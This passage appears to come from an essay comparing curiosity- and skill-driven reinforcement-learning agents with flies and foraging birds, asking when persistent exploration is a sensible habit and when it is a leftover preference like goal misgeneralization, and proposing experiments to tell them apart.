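Nine of the 20 agents either never turned or turned in only one direction. The best overall match came from DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which belongs to the competency family rather than to curiosity in the narrow sense. The program gives the agent a randomly chosen skill number z, and the reward at each step is

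r = log q(z | s) − log π(a | s, z)

Here q is a second network's estimate of the probability that the agent is using skill z, given what it senses, s. The second term rewards the agent for choosing actions, a, that are unlikely under its own policy π, which keeps its behaviour varied. The first term is −0.11 if the network gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, and −2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The agent therefore does best when each skill leads to recognizably different experiences.

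The DIAYN agent's internal activity predicted its turns with 82.1 percent accuracy, and its movements predicted them with 74.7 percent accuracy. Both figures are well above the fly's, but the ratio between them is about 1.1, the same as the fly's. In an agent trained with Never Give Up, a novelty-based method, internal activity predicted turns with 65.4 percent accuracy, which is closer to the fly's figure, but movements predicted them slightly better. DIAYN's skills also varied in their bias toward left or right turns, covering much of the range seen among the nine flies.

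Each DIAYN run kept one skill for the full 30 minutes, but this schedule does not fully explain the differences. Two other agents on the same schedule, one of them an untrained version of DIAYN, showed much narrower differences, so training contributed. The match covers only walking and turning in the dark, and flies could produce the same pattern without maximizing anything like this reward.

The agents received no reward during the test and were no longer learning, so whatever they did was carried over from training. Kutscher and colleagues treat this as routine, but it is the most interesting feature of the study for the question of leftover preferences. Still, a persistent way of moving is closer to a habit than to an unintended drive. The agents had no task to neglect, and nobody checked whether they would give anything up to keep turning left.

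Individual flies also tend to keep favouring one side. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a small brain may be limited to one fairly fixed way of exploring, while the differences between flies allow the population to cover more ground. If so, a bias that looks pointless in one fly could have been useful to its ancestors.

### When continued sampling is sensible

A critic could similarly argue that it is a mistake to call most of the behaviour in these studies a misfire, because a good forager keeps exploring. A patch that was empty yesterday may be full today, and an animal that stopped checking would eventually go hungry. The simulated bird whose worm kept moving needed its taste for novelty all its life.

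The objection is right that persistence alone proves little. How much sampling is sensible depends on what the animal gives up to do it and on how quickly its knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that a bird gives up one food item to check a second patch, and that finding the patch refilled would bring 30 extra items. If the chance of a refill grows by one percentage point for each day since the last check, a check on the third day brings an average of 0.9 items and one on the fourth day brings 1.2. Checking about every four days is therefore sensible, but a bird that checks every hour gives up far more food than it can expect to gain.

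The critic's argument also doesn't rule out a misfire, because a tendency that was once useful may not be useful now. A caged starling can't know that the dishes will never change, and its ancestors lived where food sources did change. Its sampling may be well suited to their world and wasteful in the cage. Goal misgeneralization has the same structure, since behaviour that made sense in training stops making sense after a distribution shift.

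A better test would distinguish between what an animal could still learn by visiting an option and what it gained there in the past. Experimenters could give a starling one rich dish and two poor ones under transparent covers, and keep the contents the same for weeks. The starling would have encountered one poor dish when hungry and the other when fed, but visited both equally often and equally recently. Because it could see what was in them, it would have little reason to sample either.

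A bird that ignores both poor dishes is sampling only when there is something to find out. If it keeps visiting both equally, it probably has a general urge to sample that conditions don't justify. Only a lasting preference for the dish it met when hungry would point to learned salience, because the two dishes offer the same information and differ only in their history. The experimenter could then change the contents from day to day behind opaque covers. A bird that samples for information should sample more and mainly visit whichever dish it checked least recently, while a bird with a leftover preference should keep favouring the dish it met when hungry.

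Kutscher and colleagues cite experiments that provide some evidence for the general urge. Mice sought out highly variable sights or sounds, and did so as much or more after they had become familiar with how their actions produced them. This is hard to explain as learning about the world. But the variety was still there each time, so the mice resemble an agent that is still receiving its bonus. The experiments don't show what the mice would have done once the variety stopped.

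The test is easier with artificial agents because the experimenter knows exactly how often the training world changed and can calculate how much checking was worthwhile there. Suppose a robot is trained in a building where one room in twenty changes each day, then moved to a building that never changes. If it keeps checking as often as before, it may only need more experience of the new building. But if it checks the doors that used to earn a bonus more often than other doors it knows equally well, the rate of change can't explain the difference.
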